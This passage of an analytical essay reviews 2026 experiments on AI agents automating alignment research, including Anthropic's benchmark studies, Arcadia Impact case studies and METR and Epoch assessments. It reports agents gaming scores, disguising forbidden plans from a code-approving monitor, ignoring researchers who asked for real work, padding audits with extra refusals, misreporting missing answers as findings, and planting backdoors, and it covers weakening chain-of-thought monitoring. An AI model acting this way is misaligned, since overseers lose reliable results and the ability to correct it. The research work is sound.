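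If agents turn out to lack research taste, Leike would compensate by having them try many ideas, including unpromising ones, and repeat the most interesting experiments many times. Repetition is a good way to filter out chance results. A lucky result that occurs one time in ten will recur in three independent repetitions only one time in 1,000. But a result that depends on a false assumption will keep recurring in repetitions that share the assumption. Replication therefore has to vary the models and methods, and someone has to work out which assumption to vary.

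Human research has many of the same faults. Scientists share assumptions, write for reviewers and sometimes defend false theories for decades, as Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge. Automated research should be compared with what people could do in the same time, and nobody has yet shown that it would be worse. Leike also expects people to be able to follow the work of a human-level automated researcher, because alignment is their own field.

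Developers can run an AI agent hundreds of times from the same starting point and measure how often it goes wrong, an advantage they don't have with a human scientist. But Carlsmith notes that people often have good evidence that a human colleague is honestly trying to do good research. They may lack such evidence about an AI, and must then rely more on inspecting its work.

Another commenter on the summary by Bowkis and colleagues thought it overstated the danger of false confidence. The commenter argued that people will know some AI-made research is bad without knowing which, so they will give all of it less weight. Millions of AI-written papers might then change people's minds only as much as thousands of human ones would. This is plausible, and such discounting would turn a possible disaster into a loss of productivity, but it would also remove much of the acceleration that makes automated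 research attractive. People would still have to decide how much to discount the research, which is difficult when five favourable studies may deserve the weight of one.

A third commenter, who works on verifying physical AI systems such as robots, argued that the uncheckable part is smaller than it looks, because testers can record which important situations they have covered and whether the system behaved acceptably in each. The commenter conceded that such records do not show whether the proxies are relevant to alignment. Cases in which a model changes its behaviour because someone is measuring it would be the hardest to check.

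### Sound method, limited generalisation

These replies justify testing AI on scorable tasks first. They give no reason to treat the results as typical of alignment research.

Researchers choose such tasks because they have answers, which also makes them easier for the agents. Without a score, the agents in the April experiment would have lacked their main source of guidance, and the researchers could not have graded their work. The agents' PGR of 0.97 therefore can't be used to estimate, even roughly, how well they would do on an unscored problem.

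Developers could hope that skill at tasks that are easy to score carries over to tasks that are hard to score. Bowkis and colleagues consider a model trained to predict the results of existing honesty tests in the hope that it will become good at designing new ones. If the existing tests don't really measure honesty, the model may learn their flaws. To find out, people would have to judge the new tests well, but the model was trained because they can't.

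If agents did well on crisp tasks, on tasks where experts mostly agree, and on tasks where experts often disagree, the trend would support a more cautious inference. The existing results don't form such a trend. In 2023, OpenAI's weak-to-strong training worked worst on ChatGPT preferences, the fuzziest of its tasks. In 2026, the agents' best method did better on chat preferences than on code, but they had developed it on chat preferences, with scores to guide them.

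### What a demonstration on a fuzzy task would look like

One promising design uses research projects that have ended but are too recent for the AI to have learned about in training. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving an agent the notes, code and meeting records of such a project, then comparing what it does next with what people do.

1. The organisers collect finished projects, including some whose early results looked promising but turned out to be wrong.
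2. Agents and human researchers receive the records up to the halfway point and the same budget. They choose the next experiments, run them, and state how likely the project's main conclusion is to be true.
3. Reviewers read the reports without knowing the outcome or whether a person or an AI wrote them, and say which conclusions they would trust.
4. The organisers compare the stated probabilities and the reviewers' verdicts with what later research established.

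The third step would test whether mistaken work persuades reviewers more often when an AI wrote it, which is the premise that most needs evidence.

Bowkis and colleagues also propose tests of combining evidence. Researchers could score agents on predictions about groups of related events, where treating the events as independent would lead to overconfidence. Or one team could have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers while another team, with AI help, tried to find them. Each design still needs someone to know the answer, and projects with settled outcomes are probably less fuzzy than those still in dispute. But these designs would score AI on its judgment of evidence, which the experiments in the table mostly left to people.

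Attempts at fuzzy research tasks have been modest so far. The main ones are the Anthropic alignment team's brainstorming interview, which Claude passed, and the company's June comparison of suggestions for research sessions. Leike doesn't say how the team graded the interview, and interviewers may like ideas that later fail.

Leike admits that his team doesn't know why it made so little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025. Its best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which it has labels don't benefit from reasoning, which leaves its methods nothing to improve. If so, the tasks were poor substitutes for alignment research, where careful reasoning ought to help. The problem may also be general, because examples are easiest to label in large numbers when people can judge each one quickly.

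Anthropic's next large experiment again used tasks with scores. In *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, from August 2026, Claude agents tried to improve other models' results on public benchmarks, and the company acknowledged that measuring the success of alignment research is "enormously challenging".

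## August 2026: Claude agents train models against ten alignment failures

In its next large experiment, Anthropic gave AI agents a routine alignment job: training a model to stop behaving badly. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude agents work on ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and obeying instructions hidden in a document. The April experiment had concerned one problem with one main score. This one had proper held-out tests and compared the agents with 28 experienced researchers.

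Chen and colleagues chose these failures because public benchmarks already measure them. They cite Bowkis and colleagues' warning about research that people cannot judge reliably, but consider their own task comparatively safe because they use benchmarks to judge whether a fix works. They accept the objection about scorable tasks without trying to answer it.

### From a literature survey to a score

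For each failure, the researchers picked a small open model that did badly on the relevant benchmarks. These target models had 2 to 7 billion parameters and came from other developers. The agents then followed these steps:

1. Four Claude agents search the web and write a shared survey of earlier methods, with enough detail for a reader to reproduce each one.
2. Five research agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, start work in parallel. Each reads the survey, a briefing on the failure and a leaderboard of the methods tried so far, then chooses a method of its own.
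3. The agent writes a short paper that explains the method, its motivation and its training data, and cites at least five earlier works. The system freezes this text before training, so the agent can't change its explanation to fit the result.
4. A monitor, also running on Opus 4.8, reads the code. It rejects any method that uses benchmark data or copies answers from Claude or another larger model. A second monitor rejects code that doesn't match the written proposal.
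5. The agent's program trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
6. A separate evaluator scores the trained model and posts the result. The agent starts its next attempt in a fresh session, with a file of notes on what it has already tried.

This continued for up to 48 hours or until the scores stopped rising. The agents made between 44 and 221 attempts at each failure.

In the winning method for deception, the agent trained the target model to give the same answer under pressure as it gave without pressure. For example, the model could say that Canberra is the capital of Australia, but it might answer differently if a user offered a tip for hearing what they wanted, or if the prompt contained a document naming Sydney. This training could have taught the model to contradict anything a user added, so the agent also wrote pairs of examples that differed only in whether the added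 statement was true. The model had to correct the false statement and continue from the true one. The best human proposal for deception was also based on training the model to answer as it would without pressure.

### The safety gap and the geometric mean

The agents' score is the share of the distance between the untrained model and a perfect result that training covers. On a benchmark where 1 is perfect,

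gap closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

If a model resists 40% of attacks before training and 70% afterwards, it has closed (0.7 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4), or half, of the gap. Unlike PGR, this measure uses a perfect score as its upper limit, which a small model may not be able to reach.

Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the researchers combined the results with a geometric mean. With three benchmarks, this means multiplying the three fractions and taking the cube root. A method that closes 60% of the gap on all three scores 60%. One that closes 90%, 90% and 1% has almost the same ordinary average, but its geometric mean is

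(0.9 × 0.9 × 0.01)^(1/3) ≈ 0.20

If the third benchmark doesn't improve at all, the whole score is zero. An agent therefore can't win by ignoring the hardest benchmark.

The rule also makes the final figures hard to interpret. The best method for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) closed 67.7% of the gap on one benchmark and 33.3% on another, but its overall score was 26.4%, so it must have closed only about 8% of the gap on the remaining benchmark. That score doesn't mean that the model gives in to users 26% less often.

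### Scores on the ten failures

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Says things it would otherwise call false, under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in text it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that someone has disguised | 67% |
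| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information when it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives up a correct answer to agree with the user | 26% |

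The agents were trying to raise these scores, so the scores have the same weakness as April's 0.97. But this time each failure also had a held-out benchmark that the agents never saw. For all ten failures, the leaderboard's top method beat the untrained model on that benchmark. This is much better evidence than the April experiment offered on its main task.

The held-out tests are still fairly close to the tests that the agents optimised. Chen and colleagues chose benchmarks that probe the same cause of each failure in a new setting. For example, they distinguish lying under pressure from lying when told to, and they tested only the first. For power seeking and privacy, they held out a different part of a benchmark that the agents were already using.

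A side experiment shows that a method can do well on a held-out benchmark and still fail on others. Chen and colleagues had a team of agents work on prompt injection with only one benchmark to optimise. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2.0% on another, and it made the model worse on a third (−11.9%). They concluded that the method was specific to one benchmark, yet a chart in the August version of the paper shows that it also closed 69.4% of the gap on the held-out benchmark. The main experiment is less vulnerable to this problem because its winning methods had to improve every benchmark in the set.

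The methods also worked when the researchers used them to train models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger than the original target, some from a different developer. The largest had 14 billion parameters, which is still small.

### When the audit disagrees with the benchmarks

The researchers also tested the winning methods with the auditing tool Petri. They didn't use these results to choose the methods, so Petri was the most independent test in the main experiment. Trained models behaved better than untrained ones on almost every failure, in conversations of one, three and five turns.

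The improvements varied greatly in size. The judge scored each conversation from 1 (best) to 10. In three-turn conversations, the score for prompt injection fell from 8.7 to 2.1, 86% of the way to a perfect score. The score for deception fell only from 7.5 to 5.7, or 28% of the way. The two methods had scored almost equally on the benchmarks, at 79% and 82%.

Chen and colleagues then audited weaker methods for the same two failures. On deception, a method from the middle of the leaderboard scored 5.4, no worse than the winner's 5.7. On prompt injection, the middle method scored 2.5 and the winner 2.1. Most of the benefit had therefore come by the middle of the leaderboard, and further gains in benchmark scores changed the audit results little. The researchers audited only four methods per failure, so they leave the reason open. The benchmarks may have contained no further useful signal, the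 models may have been too small to improve further, or the audit results may have kept improving too slowly to measure.

Another experiment gives more reason to doubt the benchmarks. Two new teams could train only on ideas that an AI judge considered surprising. On sycophancy, this raised the best score from 23% to 34%, but in the audit the resulting model did worse than the earlier winner and only slightly better than the untrained model. On power seeking, the score stayed at 41% while behaviour in the audit improved greatly. The scores therefore did not reliably track behaviour, as Goodhart's law would suggest when agents spend two days trying to raise a proxy.

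### What the fixes cost

Anthropic's announcement, *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), says Claude found fixes for all ten failures "without degrading capabilities". An appendix to the paper contradicts this. The researchers tested each model on general knowledge, grade-school maths and following precise instructions, such as rules about format. All ten winning methods made instruction-following worse, five of them by 9.5 to 12 percentage points. The method for reward hacking also lowered maths scores by 10 points.

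None of these drops was large enough to disqualify a method. The tests were small, with 200 to 300 questions each, so a drop had to exceed roughly 11 to 13 points before the system could distinguish it from chance. Chen and colleagues write that the check "rules out a collapse rather than certifying that capability is unchanged". But all ten scores dropped, which is hard to attribute to chance. If training had no effect on this skill, the probability of ten drops would be about one in 1,024, although some failures shared a target model and so were not fully independent.

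The agents also came close to the limit in a larger version of the experiment. Twelve agents spent a week training a 32-billion-parameter model to improve on ten kinds of behaviour at once, using scores from Petri. A model can look safer in such an audit by refusing more requests, so the researchers rejected any version that refused harmless requests measurably more often than the original. The highest-scoring version closed 48% of the gap but failed this check. The best version that passed closed 21.6%, and its estimated rate of unnecessary refusals was only just low enough. Of the 73 rejected versions, 69 had refused too much.

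These checks were useful because without them the agents would have raised their scores by making the model less helpful. But agents that search for the highest score will tend to degrade the model as far as the checks allow. Abilities that nobody tests could also get worse, as Anthropic acknowledges in its list of limitations.

### Cheating in 39 attempts

After the runs, an AI monitor read the agents' transcripts, including their reasoning, and Opus 4.8 reviewed the suspicious ones in full. It confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%, which is about four for each failure. Some of the attempts belong to more than one of these categories:

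- In 26, the agent submitted the same model again and hoped for a luckier score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model".
- In 10, it wrote training data that imitated a benchmark's format.
- In 8, it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the monitor that approved its code.

None of the 39 became a winning method. Only one reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked. The monitors and the separate evaluator seem to have worked better than the defences used in April, when agents extracted answers from the scoring server.

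The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor caught. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that the monitor caught most of it, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal plans to cheat in its reasoning. That argument seems fair for agents that wrote down how they would defend a banned method, but it is less reassuring for agents that sincerely convince themselves a shortcut is legitimate, since Mythos 5's reasoning had misled an Opus 4.8 monitor in this way. Chen and colleagues also warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

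### Twenty-eight researchers with one attempt each

In the April experiment, two of its own researchers supplied the human baseline. For August, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in technical AI safety, each of whom had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours per idea and produced 30 ideas, covering seven of the failures. Chen and colleagues then wrote the code, trained the target model three times with each idea and scored the results. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average.

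The researchers never saw a score and could not revise their proposals. The best human proposal for deception describes its settings as "starting values to tune", but nobody tuned them in response to the results. The agents saw their result on every benchmark after each attempt and could build on one another's code. Chen and colleagues say that the comparison is not direct and that the agents' figure is biased upwards because it is the best of roughly 150 scored methods.

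Even with no feedback, 150 attempts are a large advantage. Suppose that every idea, whether from a person or an agent, has a 2% chance of being excellent. The chance of at least one excellent idea is

1 − 0.98⁶ ≈ 11% for six ideas

1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 95% for 150 ideas

The agents would usually win without being any better at thinking of methods.

Anthropic's announcement gives two very different impressions of the result on deception. Its chart sets 85% of the gap closed by Claude against 20% by human researchers. The text says that Claude's best method "performed 20% better than the best human proposal". The figures measure different things:

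| Figure for deception | What it describes |
|---|---|
| 85% | The average of the best results from several agent runs |
| 82% | The best result in the run that Anthropic shows |
| 68% | The highest human score marked in the August paper |
| 20% | The average of all six human ideas |

The chart therefore compares an average of winners with an average that includes every human failure. The text probably compares 82% with 68%, since 82 is about 20% more than 68 (a difference of 14 percentage points). This comparison is fairer and shows a much smaller lead.

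The human average also combines uneven scores. The August paper shows human scores of 68% and 51% for deception. If the other four ideas scored zero, the six would average just under 20%, matching the announcement. A zero under this scoring rule can mean that an idea failed to improve a single benchmark or damaged a general ability too much. An agent that scored zero could fix the problem on its next attempt.

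The comparison on cost favours the agents more clearly. On deception, the team of five beat the best human idea after 9.7 hours, or about 48 agent-hours. At the researchers' estimate of $4 an hour for each agent, this cost about $194, not counting the GPUs used for training. Eight hours of a human researcher's time cost $1,200. A developer who wants a good fix for a measurable problem has reason to use the agents, even if the agents need more attempts than an expert would.

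To compare research skill, the organisers would have to either let people see their scores and revise their methods, or compare the human ideas with each agent's first proposal.

The study offers some evidence that agents don't need a person to choose their starting point. Agents given a human researcher's idea did no better in 30 runs than agents without one did in another 30. Five different human ideas made a team's early attempts on jailbreaks more varied, but that variety disappeared within about 20 attempts. In April, by contrast, separate starting directions had seemed to help.

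The agents relied heavily on published human research. Every team began with a survey of it, and 98% of the methods proposed for sycophancy used one published technique, in which the model learns from its own non-sycophantic answers. Removing both the survey and internet access appeared to lower the agents' score, although the researchers ran each version only once. The agents were good at adapting and combining known methods, which is a large part of ordinary research, but they seldom had to decide what a failure was or how to measure it.

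### A weaker Claude trains a stronger one

The last experiment comes closest to claim 4, that AI can do research good enough to align more capable successors. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which is slightly more capable. The two models score 156 and 158 on an index that combines many capability benchmarks. The early version had received some training on alignment-related data but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training.

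Sonnet 5 could write training data but not invent training methods. It had to improve ten kinds of behaviour together, and the researchers rejected solutions that made any of these behaviours significantly worse, increased unnecessary refusals or made the model more aware of being tested. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions. The best used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

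This result is more encouraging than April's failed trial on Sonnet 4, because it shows that an agent can find useful training data for a large commercial model when it has a score to work towards. But the score Sonnet 5 was trying to raise came from Petri, which had served as an independent test of the smaller models. Chen and colleagues report no held-out test of the finished model, so part of the 65% may reflect success at Petri's scenarios in particular.

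There is also some doubt about which failures the audit covered. The appendix that the paper cites for details lists ten categories that differ from those in the main experiment. They include self-harm, sexual content and emotional reliance, but not power seeking or reward hacking. If Sonnet 5 worked from that list, the result doesn't cover two of the failures that matter most when one AI system helps align another.

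Anthropic describes the scores as "nearly matching those of our production models". By the same measure, the released model still has 28% of the gap left and Sonnet 5's version has 35%, which is a quarter more. That result is impressive for 2,400 examples, but it is limited evidence for claim 4 because the stronger model was only slightly stronger and showed no sign of resisting the training, and the researchers already had a way to score its behaviour.

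### "15,000 times more efficient"

The announcement adds that the winning solution was "roughly 15,000 times more efficient than our production alignment procedure". The paper's claim is smaller and more specific. It compares the number of examples Sonnet 5 used with the numbers used in two published training procedures for other companies' models. Tülu 3 used about 300,000 pairs of responses, about 125 times as many as Sonnet 5, and Llama 2-Chat used more than 1.4 million human comparisons, about 580 times as many.

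If the announcement also means the number of examples, Anthropic's own procedure would use about 36 million. The company doesn't say so, and nobody outside it can check the ratio. The comparison is also uneven, because Anthropic's full procedure has to prepare a model for all its users, while Sonnet 5 concentrated on ten measured behaviours in a model that had already had some alignment training. The ratio also leaves out the roughly 50 solutions that Sonnet 5 tested to find the best one.

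### From "reliably" to "well-characterized"

The announcement and the August paper both have "reliably mitigate alignment failures" in their titles. The revised paper's title has "mitigate well-characterized alignment failures" instead. The new title is better. The agents raised the scores for every failure they worked on, but they closed less than half of the gap for four of the ten, and the audits showed that much of the behaviour could remain despite a good score. "Well-characterized" also limits the claim to problems that researchers already know how to measure.

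Other changes went in the same direction. The revision says general capability was "largely" preserved, and its abstract calls the human methods "one-shot". The August paper had said that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. The revision refers instead to benchmarks or evaluations chosen in advance, which is more accurate because people choose the benchmarks and AI models judge some of the answers. The results stayed the same, and "reliably" still appears in the body of the paper.

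In August, Chen and colleagues warned that some new failures have no benchmark, and cited Anthropic's investigation of its cybersecurity incidents. The revision keeps the warning but drops the citation, which makes the paper less informative because the investigation was the best concrete example of the problem.

Press headlines made the result sound more complete than it was. TechCrunch's *An Anthropic researcher just gave us a peek at self-improving AI* (2026) referred to "10 benchmarks", but there were ten failures with several benchmarks each. Its headline fits the experiment with Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 better than the main one, in which Claude trained other companies' small models. Four Signals' *Anthropic's Claude fixed all 10 alignment failures* (2026) relayed a headline from The New Stack that continues, "Then it tried to cheat 2.4% of the time." None of the failures was completely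 fixed, and the cheating happened during the search for fixes, not afterwards. But the headline did mention the cheating alongside the success, where readers would notice it.

### Failures that have no benchmark

For problems with good measures of success, the August study strengthens the case for claim 3, that AI can do alignment research. The agents worked on ten problems instead of one, and their methods passed tests not used in developing them. The agents also wrote explanations that people could read, as Wen and colleagues had recommended in April.

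People still chose the failures and the benchmarks, checked by hand that the benchmarks measured the right thing, and decided which side effects to look for. The agents' success depended on this work, including the choice of benchmarks. When the researchers gave three teams only one jailbreak benchmark each, every team raised its score, but the winning methods barely improved average scores on other benchmarks.

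The study also relied on Claude at nearly every stage. Opus 4.8 proposed the methods, approved the code and confirmed the cheating, while Sonnet 4.6 wrote the first literature survey and both conducted and judged the audits of the small models. Some benchmarks used fixed rules instead of an AI judge, which provides a partial check. But if Claude models share a mistaken idea of honest behaviour, the mistake could recur at several of these stages, as Bowkis and colleagues feared.

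Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method has nothing to optimise when a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark. They suggest training a model to predict how the next generation of models will fail, based on the failures of earlier generations, and having AI turn a few examples of a new failure into a realistic test. Both proposals would give agents some of the work that people did in this experiment, and each would need its own evidence that it works.

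Failures that take longer to test would also be harder to study this way. The agents could try more than 100 methods for most failures because training a model with each one took about half an hour and the tests were short. Some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so a single test could take longer than this experiment's whole search. Chen and colleagues expect alignment research on such problems to continue but, like Griffin, worry that it could fall behind research on capabilities.

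## August to December 2026: Company plans and outside checks

Chen and colleagues worried that alignment research could fall behind research on capabilities. OpenAI hopes to build one system that does both kinds of research. Its September 6 post, *Research acceleration* (2026), announced that the company had reached its goal of having an "automated research intern" by that month. The post added that a full automated AI researcher, which OpenAI hopes to have by March 2028, "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher".

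In 2023, the goal of OpenAI's Superalignment team was to build an automated alignment researcher. OpenAI's new plan is to build a general AI researcher, which could work on alignment among other subjects.

### Evidence for the research intern

OpenAI defines the intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Most of OpenAI's evidence concerns how much people use such systems. By mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every workday of human labour in the research organisation. Experiments per researcher had reached a record, though OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown.

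The agents' success rate on tasks that researchers gave them is the most direct evidence of their ability, and it generally rose between January and July. An AI classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI counted only tasks for which it could find a ground truth, so the figures leave out research whose results are harder to check. Among the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning was still a minimal part of what the agents wrote.

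The post cites no alignment result. Its sentence about an automated alignment researcher is an argument that research skills carry over to alignment. That is plausible for writing code and running experiments, and Anthropic's April and August results support it. It is much less certain for interpreting safety results, and OpenAI says people still judge which ideas and results to pursue.

Fortune's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) exaggerated the usage figure by describing the 3.1 workdays of "effort" as more than three days of "research output". An agent that spends a day on a useless experiment adds a day of effort but no output. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* correctly explained that the figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

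### Pachocki's essay on alignment and pacing

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), published a more worried essay, *An Alien Mind*, on the same day. He wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until developers share safety standards, and he wants companies to direct their increasingly automated research toward alignment.

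The essay doesn't describe an alignment advance made by AI either. People devised both of its examples of past progress, RLHF and chain-of-thought monitoring (reading a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions). Pachocki reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, but credits advances OpenAI had long been working on.

Two of Pachocki's observations give reason to doubt that the plan will be easy. One is that current training methods improve easily measured abilities faster than hard-to-measure ones. If so, an automated researcher will probably be good at raising benchmark scores before it is good at judging whether the benchmarks matter.

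Chain-of-thought monitoring is also becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and developers have to supervise those messages. Models are also better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing any reasoning down. In August, Anthropic relied on its agents' written reasoning to estimate how often they cheated. Developers could lose much of this evidence just as they hand more research to agents.

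Kahn found the essay circular because Pachocki's strongest argument for training smarter models quickly is the need for defences against other AI. I think there is a tension, though Pachocki partly resolves it by saying that confidence in safety must limit scaling. The harder problem is that automated alignment research may need models too capable for current methods to monitor.

Slowing down also doesn't automatically help alignment research, which gets more computing power only if the company decides to give it more. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models after early signs of dangerous hacking ability. Over the next week, reinforcement learning work used 59.2% less computing power on those models, but increased use of other models offset about 85% of the drop.

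### Three runs at Arcadia Impact

As of early December 2026, no independent group appears to have published a replication of Anthropic's April or August experiment. The April experiment would be fairly cheap and easy to repeat with Anthropic's published code and data. The closest work so far is three case studies by the alignment team at Arcadia Impact, which used a similar setup on different problems. They can't confirm Anthropic's scores, but they show how such agents behave when another team runs them.

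In each run, four to six Claude agents received a task and a description of how the team would score it. They typically worked for about 16 hours and made about 200 submissions, each with a hypothesis and a result. A program scored the submissions on a held-out measure and posted the scores to a leaderboard. As in April, the agents could see those scores, so the measure was soon no longer truly held out.

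The team also needed to know what the agents were trying to do. Its best tool was the *check-in*, in which researchers copy an agent's conversation partway through a run and ask the copy about its work. A judge model then scores the agent from 0, if the agent is pursuing only a good measurement, to 100, if it is pursuing what the researchers wanted.

The first task was to teach a model bundles of invented associations, such as red, dog and triangle, so that it could fill in the missing items when given one or two. The model also had to remain coherent. Scores rose steadily, and the researcher in charge thought the run had gone well, but the check-ins showed that one agent had abandoned its own experiment to copy a competitor. Another had stopped using the public test and was optimising directly for the held-out one. A third had treated the held-out score as mostly noise and made more than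 ten nearly identical submissions in a row to try for a lucky result.

The second task was to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger, that would survive further training on other data. The agents reached the maximum score almost immediately. They then devised their own harder tests, used them to improve their methods, and found a way to make the backdoors survive random fine-tuning. The team considered this its most successful run by far, and a second attempt with one fewer agent had similar results.

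The third task, the fuzziest of the three, was to gather evidence for a blog post arguing that Claude's opinions are spreading among AI safety researchers who use it. An AI judge scored the submissions. The agents soon realized that the judge was inconsistent, and they resubmitted the same text until it happened to score well. After about 150 submissions, the post had hardly changed. When the researchers stepped in and asked for good research, the agents kept following their original instruction to raise the score. A rerun with a different Claude model, more time and no intervention had almost the same result.

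Agents in both of Anthropic's experiments had also relied on luck, so the behaviour doesn't depend on one company's experimental design, though all of these agents were Claude models. A commenter on the case studies reported the same behaviour in a personal project. The commenter had told Claude that its true goal was to do well on a hidden test and that the visible score was only a proxy, but Claude still spent its last 13 submissions on different random seeds for one algorithm.

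The backdoor run is not enough to show that agents do better research without a score to maximize, because the comparison covers only three tasks, which differed in many other ways. The third task's instructions also specified which conclusion agents should argue for, which the team acknowledges may have encouraged them to misrepresent results. The backdoor run is still interesting because the agents noticed that a measure had stopped being useful and replaced it. In Anthropic's experiments, people had done this.

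### Why the logs were hard to read

The researchers missed the cheating in the first run, and in the third they dismissed a rerun that included some real work. For example, an agent that restarted with no memory of the contest began collecting data from an online forum for alignment researchers. Arcadia's team suspects that people who already have an impression of a run will ask an AI to search the logs for whatever they expect to find.

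Another obstacle was that the agents' descriptions filled up with private abbreviations and names of settings over each run, until outsiders could hardly tell what an experiment had tested. This happened even in the successful backdoor run, where the researchers still needed to verify the work. Wen and colleagues had said in April that they could check their agents' methods fairly quickly, but that may be harder when a run produces hundreds of poorly explained results.

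Check-ins help with the volume, but an agent can lie in them. Another commenter pointed out that a direct answer is addressed to the person asking and is weaker evidence than the record of what the agent submitted. The question about whether the agent would behave differently without a competition might also change the answer by suggesting that something is wrong. The team agrees that nobody should rely heavily on check-ins.

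A third comment suggested a more promising approach, having the research agent submit written instructions for a separate agent to carry out. Only the second agent's result would count, so the instructions would have to be clear and complete. This would also make it harder to hide a method that works only because of a lucky random seed. The approach resembles the proposal to have a translator rewrite a model's solution in checkable form.

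### METR measures progress at Anthropic

The best outside evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR staff spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing employees and studying internal data.

METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the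 acceleration. If that is right and the pace doubled, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's contribution.

Readers can't check much of this. METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR also says much of the removed evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

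The assessment doesn't measure progress in alignment. A model can improve on coding benchmarks without becoming more honest, and Anthropic can develop such models faster without learning how to test their honesty. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, which would have been more relevant. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped that check before METR reached a conclusion.

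METR's estimate does have indirect implications for alignment research. If agents speed up well-specified capabilities work, they can probably speed up well-specified alignment experiments too, since much of the coding and testing is the same. Faster capabilities work may also leave alignment researchers less time. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

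ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, gives a reason to expect slower progress. The essay's model divides the value of a research idea into three parts: the gain in a small experiment, the share of the gain that survives at full scale, and how well the measured gain reflects what the researchers really want. Suppose an alignment method closes 80% of a gap in small models, half of that improvement survives in a large one, and half of what remains reflects better behaviour outside the benchmark. The real improvement is then

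0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2

or 20% of the gap. Developers can train AI to predict what will survive at full scale, because they can run the large experiment and see. They have no comparable way to check whether the measure is the right one. When ronbodkin assumes that AI's judgment on this last point improves at a sixth of the speed of its judgment about scale, the predicted date for AI that outperforms the top experts moves from June 2027 to February 2029.

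Both dates depend heavily on the assumptions, but the distinction helps explain Anthropic's results. The April method produced no measurable gain when it was moved to a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4. In August, the best method for deception did far better on the benchmarks than in the audit, which suggests that the benchmarks were an incomplete measure.

METR also disagreed with Anthropic about how soon the acceleration had become serious. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. That threshold also concerns the automation of research in general, and passing it would not show that AI can do alignment research well.

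### Epoch AI tries to automate its own work

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested models on its own staff's work, including planning research projects, analysing data and designing graphics. Its evaluators marked the results against the standards they apply to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the two best models met 65% of those standards on average. Models did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones.

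In one failure especially relevant to automated research, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their text limit too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. A safety study with the same mistake could report that a model never acts harmfully when the model had only reached the text limit before it could act.

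Epoch AI repeated the exercise with newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two are about level on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

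That preference is a problem for any plan in which AI reviews AI-written research. Anthropic's more reassuring tests for self-preference aren't conclusive, because the models had information showing that the work they were grading was their own. If a reviewing model ranks its own mediocre study above a better human one, more rounds of AI review won't fix the mistake.

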